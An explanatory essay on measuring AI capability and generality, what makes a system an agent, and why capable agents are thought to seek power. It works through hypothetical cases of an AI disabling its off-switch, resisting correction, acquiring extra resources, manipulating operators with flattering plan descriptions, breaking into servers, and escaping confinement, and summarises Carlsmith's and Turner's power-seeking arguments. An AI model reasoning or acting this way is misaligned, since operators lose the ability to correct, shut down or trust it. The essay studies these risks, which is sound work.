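An agent that can do only the simplest task outscores the generalist. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raised the general problem that the weights strongly favour the simplest tasks. A high score means that an agent does well on average under these weights, but its ability may still be spread unevenly across tasks.

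There are other reasons not to use Υ as a measure of power. No program can compute K exactly, so any test of a real system has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They suggested that some machine-learning algorithms might do comparatively well, but outscoring people would be weak evidence that an algorithm could take control from them.

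### Generality as a separate quantity

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measured level and breadth separately. They began by arranging tasks by difficulty. For each difficulty *h*, let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

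An agent is fully general, on their account, if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. They measured how far a curve departs from this ideal by its spread, and defined generality as the reciprocal of the spread:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*, and Γ = 1/*S*

*M* is larger when more of an agent's successes are on hard tasks, so if two agents have the same capability, the one that does better on easy tasks is more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also defined a normalised version that ranges from −1 to +1. In the table, difficulty ranges from 0 to 10 and all three agents have the same capability.

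| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.07 | −1 |

This definition can give surprising results if we treat complexity as difficulty. In the example with three environments, the specialist in the simplest one counts as fully general because it solves everything up to its limit, while the generalist that scores 0.5 everywhere gets a normalised generality of 0. But a complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter described a very complex one that is also very easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The metric works better when tasks from many subjects share one scale of difficulty. A chess engine then gets a low score for generality, because it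 solves the chess problems but fails trivial problems in everything else.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had 48 people and 12 programs complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but failed others that followed a different, simple pattern. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so you could predict almost nothing about how general someone was from how capable they were.

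The choice of difficulty scale matters a lot. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 on one scale and 0.11 on another. To compare a language model with a person, we would need a scale that covers writing a poem, repairing a pipe and breaking into a computer, and there is no generally accepted scale that does.

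This work is useful for safety because it connects how general an agent is to how predictable its abilities are. If a fully general agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one, so its operators can work out what it can do from a few tests. An uneven agent might fail an easy test and then succeed at something much harder.

### Levels and scores for AGI

More recent proposals compare AI systems with people directly, without mathematics. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of performance, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes. The lowest is "No AI", and the next is "Emerging", for a system that equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso"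 systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and that a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Each system is also classed as narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays Go, counted as a narrow virtuoso, while the language models of about 2024 counted only as emerging AGI.

The levels helped people stop talking about AGI as a single endpoint, but they don't settle how broad a system is. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must master to count as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the simple division into narrow and general and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Breadth also depends on the level of performance required, because Morris and colleagues defined it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches "a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI'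 as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose the tasks by adapting tests that psychologists use on people, and divided them into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. The table shows the scores they gave two OpenAI models.

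| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

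GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Its scores in individual areas are more interesting than the total, because it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. If general AI means an AI that can keep learning new domains, storing memories matters more than its 10% weight suggests. A system with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90% even if it forgot everything it learned.

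The test also gives no credit for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. A model could become better than every living mathematician without gaining a point. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to measure human-level AI and not economic value. But the cap makes the score a poor guide to relevance, which might depend on a single superhuman ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out the ability to act autonomously, and doesn't make clear whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

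Better tests may not arrive quickly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare systems with people. Some psychologists doubt that there is a single thing to measure. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told *Scientific American* that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. She argued that abilities can interfere with each other, as when young children learn quickly but plan badly. This is a good argument against ranking every mind on one scale, but a system with many separate abilities could still be powerful.

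Demonstrations on large real tasks avoid some of these problems but create others. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code or the records of the run. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents might have copied parts from the internet. The reviewers still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

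### The trouble with being half powerful

Scores as uneven as GPT-5's support an objection that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in a comment on *Advanced agent properties*. He thought Arbital switched between two views: that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents, and that most of the main difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where an AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky often described problems as hard precisely because the AI was not yet efficient, especially at predicting people.

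Suppose an AI is excellent at finding security holes but bad at predicting what its operators would approve of. It might break into another company's server to finish a routine job. An AI that predicted its operators perfectly would predict that they'd object, although it might do it anyway. The weaker system is dangerous because it is much better at breaking into servers than at predicting when its operators would object. Christiano also doubted Yudkowsky's guesses about which abilities would come early, and he wanted ways of controlling AI that would work for a wide range of strengths and weaknesses.

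Arbital's own material gives him some support. According to Arbital, an AI can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* places computer chess at this stage by 1986, when programs were clearly weaker than a master but could play some surprising moves.

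Yudkowsky's emphasis on extreme power is still reasonable for other problems. People can more easily notice and correct the mistakes of a partly capable system, and a method that works on such a system may fail once the system learns to predict people. Christiano's objection is strongest against the idea that AI will jump from being too weak to matter to being strong at everything. A list of separate thresholds describes systems with uneven abilities better than the usual progression from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises.

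### Ability and control over the world

A very capable system may control almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many delays separate a new AI capability from its economic effects. Someone has to build a product, companies have to change how they work, and regulators may have to agree. AI's influence on the economy can therefore grow much more slowly than its test scores.

They don't apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. The harm then depends on whether the new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that acted against its owner's wishes, because slow adoption wouldn't stop it from taking on more than people had given it to do.

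How much a powerful AI could take is a central point of disagreement. Yudkowsky compared a superhuman AI to a Go program that gives the world's best player a two-stone advantage and still wins. He thought that a sufficiently powerful AI might start with $1,000 and dominate the stock market within a month, or talk its way out of confinement through a restricted channel. The comparison is reasonable, but even a perfect Go player would lose to an opponent with enough extra stones, and nobody knows how large an advantage people have in the real world. They own the power stations, factories and off-switches, but have connected most of these to computers, which may weaken that advantage.

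One proposal avoids the question by including control in the definition. It singles out "superhuman strategic agents", systems that, in their actual situation, are better than the best groups of people at taking strategic action. A system that is only better at thinking about strategy doesn't qualify. An AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power, and an AI on someone's laptop qualifies only if it has the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. People would then concentrate on measuring and limiting systems that come near this level, and worry less about those that are obviously far below it.

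This definition matches the danger closely, but it makes a system's power depend on its circumstances. A model could go from harmless to superhuman because someone gave it ten billion dollars. Its builders need to know beforehand whether that would be safe, so they still need a measure of what the system could do with more resources. Using human groups as the comparison is also awkward. One critic of the proposal pointed out that even very capable groups can't do much without resources, so beating them may not be very impressive.

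### Is a corporation powerful?

A large corporation already has resources, makes plans across many fields and knows that a court could dissolve it. It can learn a new business by hiring people who understand that business. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles judged that corporations are more or less agents in the relevant sense, since they make decisions and act to achieve goals. He assumed for simplicity that they don't use AI, but many large ones now do.

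Corporations fall short on the thresholds that depend on quality of thought. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says they are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. A company can inspect a million photographs much faster than any individual, but it can't play chess much better than its best player, because ten thousand weaker players can't combine their ideas into one brilliant move. On work that doesn't divide well, Arbital rates corporations somewhere between below average and very able by human standards.

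People make a corporation's plans, so other people can usually understand those plans if they discover them. And a corporation can't double its intelligence by buying more computers, unless it uses them to run AI. Arbital concludes that corporations lack most of the properties that would let a single mistake in their goals kill everyone at once. They can still do great harm over many years, and a corporation that builds a powerful AI might decide the outcome of the larger dilemma. Under the strategic definition, the strongest corporations are among the human groups that an AI would have to beat.

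## What makes a system an agent

A program can be powerful without being an agent. A chess engine finds equally good moves whether it plays them itself or prints them for a human to consider. Many proposals for limited AI try to keep this kind of ability and remove whatever makes an agent hard to control. Whether that can work depends on what an agent consists of and which parts a builder can take out.

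### The agent loop

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes an agent's work as a loop of five steps: observing the world, modelling it, forecasting the effects of its options, choosing among them and acting. The loop then repeats, beginning with the results of the action. An advanced nonagent is a cognitively powerful program that carries out only some of these steps. The table gives three examples.

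| Nonagent | How it departs from the loop |
|---|---|
| Planning oracle | It ranks plans on the assumption that people will follow them, and leaves people to carry them out |
| Imitator | It produces what a particular person would produce, instead of whatever has the best forecast effects |
| Pure predictor | It reports probabilities and never searches for a plan |

An imitator that answers a shoe shop's email, for example, writes what the usual clerk would write, even if a different reply would sell more shoes. A pure predictor might report a 20% chance that a dam will fail this winter and leave the engineers to decide what to do.

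Removing only the last step does not turn an agent into a planning oracle. The builders also have to change how the system chooses. If they only replace an ordinary agent's robot arms with a screen, the words on the screen become its actions. It will choose the words it expects to have the best effects, and it will treat the people reading them as one more part of the world to steer.

### Two ways to rank a plan

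Write U for the value of the outcome, E for its expected (average) size, and do(π) for the event that the system outputs plan π. An ordinary agent with a screen picks the plan that maximises

E[U | do(π)]

A planning oracle picks the plan that maximises

E[U | do(π), people follow π]

Suppose there are two plans, and a plan that nobody follows is worth nothing.

| Plan | Value if people follow it | Chance that they follow it | Expected value of showing it |
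|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| B | 60 | 90% | 54 |

The planning oracle picks A because 100 is more than 60, while the agent picks B because 54 is more than 30. Nothing about B is sinister so far. A doctor may also recommend a treatment that patients will tolerate over a better one that they won't.

But the agent can also raise its score by making people more likely to obey. If a flattering description of plan A raises the chance that people follow it from 30% to 60%, showing A is worth 60 and beats B. The agent therefore has a reason to write that description whether or not the description is honest. The planning oracle gains nothing from flattering A, because it already treats A as certain to happen.

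This safeguard worsens the outcome, since the plan the oracle ranks highest yields 30 on average when the operators could have had 54. It also protects people only from manipulation. If the builders have badly described what they value, a plan that scores 100 may be terrible, and the oracle will recommend it without manipulating anyone.

The condition "people follow π" is also hard to define. Suppose π is a plan to evacuate a city. People would normally refuse, so an oracle that treats their obedience as evidence may infer that something terrible has already happened, and plan for that. The builders want the oracle to assume that people obey without treating this as evidence of what has already happened, but nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of how to do this.

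### The tool AI debate of 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His model for a tool was Google Maps. According to his definition, which Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) quotes, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of that action and other actions that score well. An agent does the same calculation and executes the action.

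He had already written the idea as pseudocode in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In simplified form, it is:

```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    remember the action with the highest score
report the best action
```

Changing "report" to "carry out" in the last line turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky accepted that a programmer could probably make this change easily. He also expected AI to develop as tools, but his argument that tools are safer doesn't depend on that forecast.

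Armstrong illustrated the argument with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two solutions, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would list both solutions and let people choose the cure.

Yudkowsky replied that the short program hides the difficult parts, which are understanding what the user wants, predicting outcomes, searching for actions and explaining the result. No program can go through "each possible action". Even a route planner checks only some of the routes, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as what it is looking for.

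A good plan can be hard to explain because it may rest on reasoning that people can't follow. Suppose a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. Biologists can't check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the tool or do without the cure. The builders might then score the tool partly on how well its users understand its predictions. But that score depends on what users believe and do after reading the answer, so the tool is again choosing words for their effects on people.

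Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe planning oracle would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He still thought that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and that a system that never modified itself would spare its builders one part of the work.

Armstrong was more pessimistic. He thought the most efficient plan for curing disease would probably be a long series of commands, emails and payments, so people would be judging a summary rather than the plan itself. He also imagined a plan with instructions to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude and so on. A tool wouldn't propose this plan, because people would stop after the first few deaths and the plan would fail. It would instead propose plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late.

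But this holds only if the tool takes people's reactions into account, as the agent does when it picks plan B. A planning oracle that assumed people would obey might rank the murderous plan first, and they could then read it and refuse. One commenter on the post argued that once a plan's score depends on how the operators respond to seeing it, the tool is choosing its output for its consequences. Another held that a true tool has no stake in the result and only reports which plans score highest.

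Karnofsky's pseudocode doesn't resolve his disagreement with Armstrong, because "predict" could mean predicting what happens if people perform the action or what happens if the program displays it. Armstrong also assumed a superintelligence, while Karnofsky, as one commenter suspected, was probably thinking of a less powerful system whose reasoning people could inspect.

### How a nonagent can fail

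A system designed as a nonagent can fail by coming to plan anyway. Arbital gives the example of a system that imitates a person's work very accurately. People plan, so the system may have to reproduce their planning to get the details right, which would bring back the dangers of planning. Similarly, developers might train a system by reinforcing whatever behaviour earns high rewards, without building in any forecasts. After enough training, the most successful behaviour may come from a planner that has formed inside the system. That would be worse in one way than an ordinary agent, because the designers could not easily see the planning.

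The other danger is that the system becomes useless. A pure predictor still has to choose which line of reasoning to pursue next, and a good way to choose is to estimate which will be most useful, but this involves a small amount of planning. If the builders forbid it, the predictor may reason so inefficiently that other people's agents overtake it. Scientist AI, a recent proposal, is an attempt to build a predictor that avoids this problem.

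These failures are all hypothetical, and Arbital does not claim that every nonagent must suffer one of them. But they show that the designers of a good proposal would have to know which parts of agency cause which dangers and which mental abilities the job requires, and then find a dangerous part that the job doesn't need. Proposing an AI "without emotions" isn't enough, because the pseudocode above contains no emotions and can still recommend killing everyone.

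### Tests for agency

The loop describes how an agent works inside, which is hard to check in a system that nobody designed step by step. Some definitions avoid this difficulty by being very broad. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this works reliably for a wide range of its behaviour, Dennett would call it an intentional system. The stance works very well for a chess opponent, whose next move is easier to predict from their wish to win than from the state of their neurons. The test is awkward for safety because people may have to watch a system behave before they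 can tell whether it passes, and its builders would like to know earlier.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for whether a system is an agent, which it defines as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. But a company that sets its prices to maximise profit is one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

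The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it aims for 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The table shows how the mouse's chances of getting the cheese change when an experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or how often the cheese is on the right.

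| Situation | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse reaches the square it aims for only 25% of the time | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse learns of the changes and switches to aiming left in both altered situations, it is choosing its direction to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' method uses many such experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

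A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater whenever the room got cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The same goes for many AI systems trained by rewards. Once trained, such a system may carry on as before when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different system if the actions had had those effects during training.

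The test also distinguishes the two ways of ranking a plan. Suppose people become readier to accept demanding plans, and the chance that they follow plan A rises from 30% to 80%. A system that counts the real effects of its output switches from B to A, because A now scores 80 and B scores 54. A planning oracle picks A before and after the change. Its choice doesn't depend on how easily people can be persuaded, so it isn't trying to persuade them.

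Kenton and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to find a flaw in an earlier safety proposal. Systems that recommend videos or articles may push people towards extreme opinions, because people with such opinions click more predictably. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. But developers usually build such a model from records of past behaviour. If people had reacted to recommendations differently, the model would be different and so would the system's choices. The system can therefore still steer people's opinions, even though the diagram of the proposal appears to rule this out.

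These tests are for deciding whether a system is an agent at all. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead rates a system separately, from 0 to 5, on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is how much the system does without supervision. Efficacy is how far it can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity is higher when the system has to divide its goal into parts and balance them.

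| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings are rough judgements about systems that are now old, but they show why a single ranking wouldn't work. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but also one of the narrowest. The efficacy scale also quantifies the benefit of leaving the last step of the loop to people, since a system that acts only through people scores one level lower than one that acts physically with the same degree of impact. An oracle whose plans completely reshaped the world would get a 4, the same as the car.

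### Three systems

The accounts agree fairly well about a language-model agent and less well about simpler systems.

| System | Steps of the loop | Easy to predict from a goal? | Adapts if its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The first four | Yes, but knowing the algorithm works as well | To changes on the roads, not to changes in drivers |
| Chatbot | All five, if text counts as an action | Partly | Often within a conversation, otherwise through retraining |
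| Language-model agent | All five, over and over | Usually, with lapses | Usually, if it can see the change |

A route planner that learns of a closed road will choose another route, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test in a small way. But if drivers began to ignore its advice, it would keep recommending the same routes, because its goal is to find short routes on a map and doesn't include getting drivers to follow them. In this respect it is a real planning oracle, and it is harmless because it can only choose among roads.

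A chatbot is harder to classify. Developers first train it to predict human writing, which makes it partly an imitator, but many developers then train it further on how people rate its answers. If people started to rate flattering answers higher, the next version would flatter them more. The chatbot and its training process together may therefore be an agent that seeks approval, even if the chatbot itself never plans to please anybody.

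In a language-model agent, the surrounding software creates a feedback loop by showing the model the result of each command before it chooses the next. The model can then try something else if a command fails. The system clearly qualifies as an agent, but we can't infer from this how consistently it pursues the goal its user gave it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

It is tempting to measure goal-directedness by how often a system succeeds, but a system may fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much of its ability a model uses:

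GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. When there are four blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average and the best two make one of 17 cm. Suppose separate tests show that a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. It has gained 0.9 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.5. A model that measured less accurately and could average only 15.9 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

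Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for three, four and five blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the environment also replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor tower without doing so. The length of the conversation didn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally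 did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Encouragement had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

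A low score could also mean that a model was pursuing a different goal, since Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may, for example, train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's agents, many of which use such models.

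*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes what looks like the opposite problem. It reports tests of computer-operating agents on tasks where a sensible person would stop or ask a question. One task was to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a machine that couldn't hold it. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, 63.3% and 65.5%, and completed the undesirable task in 38.9% and 35.5% of cases. The tests used tasks chosen to invite this mistake, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower.

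The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent can put too little effort into a goal and still be too slow to question it. For example, somebody rushing through a list of chores may skip careful measuring and also fail to notice that one of the chores makes no sense.

Neither experiment looked inside the models, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the model move to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, some open and some full of walls. As one would expect, it chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

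When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggested that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of a habit from training interfering with the goal in the prompt.

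They then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Using activity from before the model began to reason, a probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid. It identified up to about 76% of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. The model's moves were the best available on this reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues took this as a sign that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

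This is suggestive, but even a wrong map will make some mistakes look like good moves by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. In the grids most like mazes, where there are fewer good moves, the figure fell to 37.4%. The true grid also matched more of the model's moves, about 87%, than the reconstructed map did, although blurring in the probe could explain that.

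The probes found signs of plans as well. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to have formed a rough route before it wrote anything about it. It is less clear whether the model uses the map and plan that the probes read to choose its moves, because its moves didn't change when the researchers altered the activity at those same points in a single layer of the network.

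## Why capable agents are thought to need alignment

Most of the worry about capable agents comes from one argument, that a system will have reasons to keep itself running, gain resources and avoid correction if it chooses plans by their consequences, understands its own situation and is capable enough to act on that understanding. Its final goal hardly matters, unless that goal rules out such behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same useful steps towards them. A mistake in such a system's goal would be much harder to fix than a mistake in a route planner, since the system would have a reason to stop people from fixing it.

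### The off-switch

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to find a cheaper way to make a vaccine. The AI values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it will certainly succeed if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. It could prevent this, but doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.05.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
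| Disable the switch | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

The AI therefore disables the switch. If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* the value of the goal and *c* the value the AI gives up to prevent the shutdown, the AI prevents it whenever *pV* > *c*. This calculation doesn't depend on a fear of death or on anything specific to vaccines. The operators could remove the incentive by making the AI give up four times as much to disable the switch, or by cutting the chance that they use it to 5%, but a switch they almost never use doesn't give them much control.

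The case for gaining resources is similar. If the AI has an 80% chance of success with its present computers and a 90% chance with extra ones, and getting the extra ones lowers its expected utility by 0.05, it gets them, because 0.85 is more than 0.80. For the AI, correction is like a shutdown. If the operators change its goal to designing a malaria drug, it won't finish the vaccine, so by its present goal the correction is a loss.

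This reasoning needs several ingredients, and it stops if any of them is missing.

| Missing ingredient | What happens |
|---|---|
| Planning by consequences | A program that follows fixed rules never compares 0.80 with 0.95 |
| Strategic awareness | The AI compares ways of making the vaccine, but its model of the world contains no switch |
| Ability | The AI works out that disabling the switch would help, but can't do it |
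| Indifference to its operators' wishes | The AI counts resisting them as a loss, and the loss outweighs the gain |

A chess engine plans very well but has no strategic awareness, since it models only the board. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) classifies the Go program AlphaGo the same way. A faster computer would make either program better at its game but no closer to reasoning about its own off-switch.

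An AI's limited ability is an unreliable protection because ability comes in degrees. Suppose the operators would shut the AI down at once if it tried to disable the switch and failed. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it is worth *s* − 0.05 to the AI, which is more than the 0.80 from leaving the switch alone only when *s* is above 85%. An AI with a 60% chance of success would leave the switch alone, and its operators couldn't easily tell it from an AI that respected their wishes. Carlsmith noted that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until something made behaving badly the better option for it.

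Builders would prefer to rely on the last row of the table. If the AI counts resistance as a loss of 0.3, disabling the switch is worth only 0.65, so the AI leaves it alone. But if the operators become worried and the chance of a shutdown rises to 60%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.40, and the AI disables it. The loss has to be large enough for every situation the AI will meet. The builders also have to define resistance well enough to cover talking the operators out of using the switch.

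### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into a forecast, up to 2070, about what he called APS systems. These have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means beating the best humans at at least some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means the model is good enough for the system to answer questions like "what would happen if people tried to turn me off?" about as well as a person could.

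He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
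| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Together these give about 5%. Carlsmith published that estimate in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called his numbers unstable, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%. The first four premises, which cover a trillion-dollar failure, multiply to 13.5%. His 5% total is less than half of that, so he thought people would more likely than not contain even a failure that large. Treating the first premise as certain and keeping his other original numbers gives about 8%.

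An argument with many premises can make its conclusion look too unlikely, because people are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100% and may forget how much the truth of one should raise their confidence in the next. Carlsmith pointed this out and checked his estimate with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%. He added that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power even if some of the premises are false.

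He focused on power because other failures are easier to contain. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flawed goal makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The blackout could do serious harm, but engineers can see it and repair the system. They would have a much harder job if the AI broke into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted when they tried to disconnect it.

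Carlsmith allowed that some flawed planners might not do such things, because training might produce a system that never considers plans for gaining power, much as most people never consider murder. He was doubtful about this comparison, because murder rarely serves most people's aims, and people in violent and lawless places probably consider it more often. If an AI had a goal that power would serve, and understood this perfectly well, it would have to keep overlooking the option of seeking power.

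One objection is that people plan and understand their situation, yet most don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith replied that it depends on how much effort gaining power takes. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Other critics say that people like power because evolution favoured those who sought it, and that AI has no such history. But the off-switch calculation doesn't involve evolution. The better version of this objection is that developers can train AI systems not to seek power, a goal that did not guide human evolution. This is one reason Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40%.

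### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

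Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, where it then stays forever: switched off, in a workshop or in a library. We assign the rewards 5, 2 and 1 to these states in every possible order.

| Off | Workshop | Library | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Workshop |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Library |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Library |

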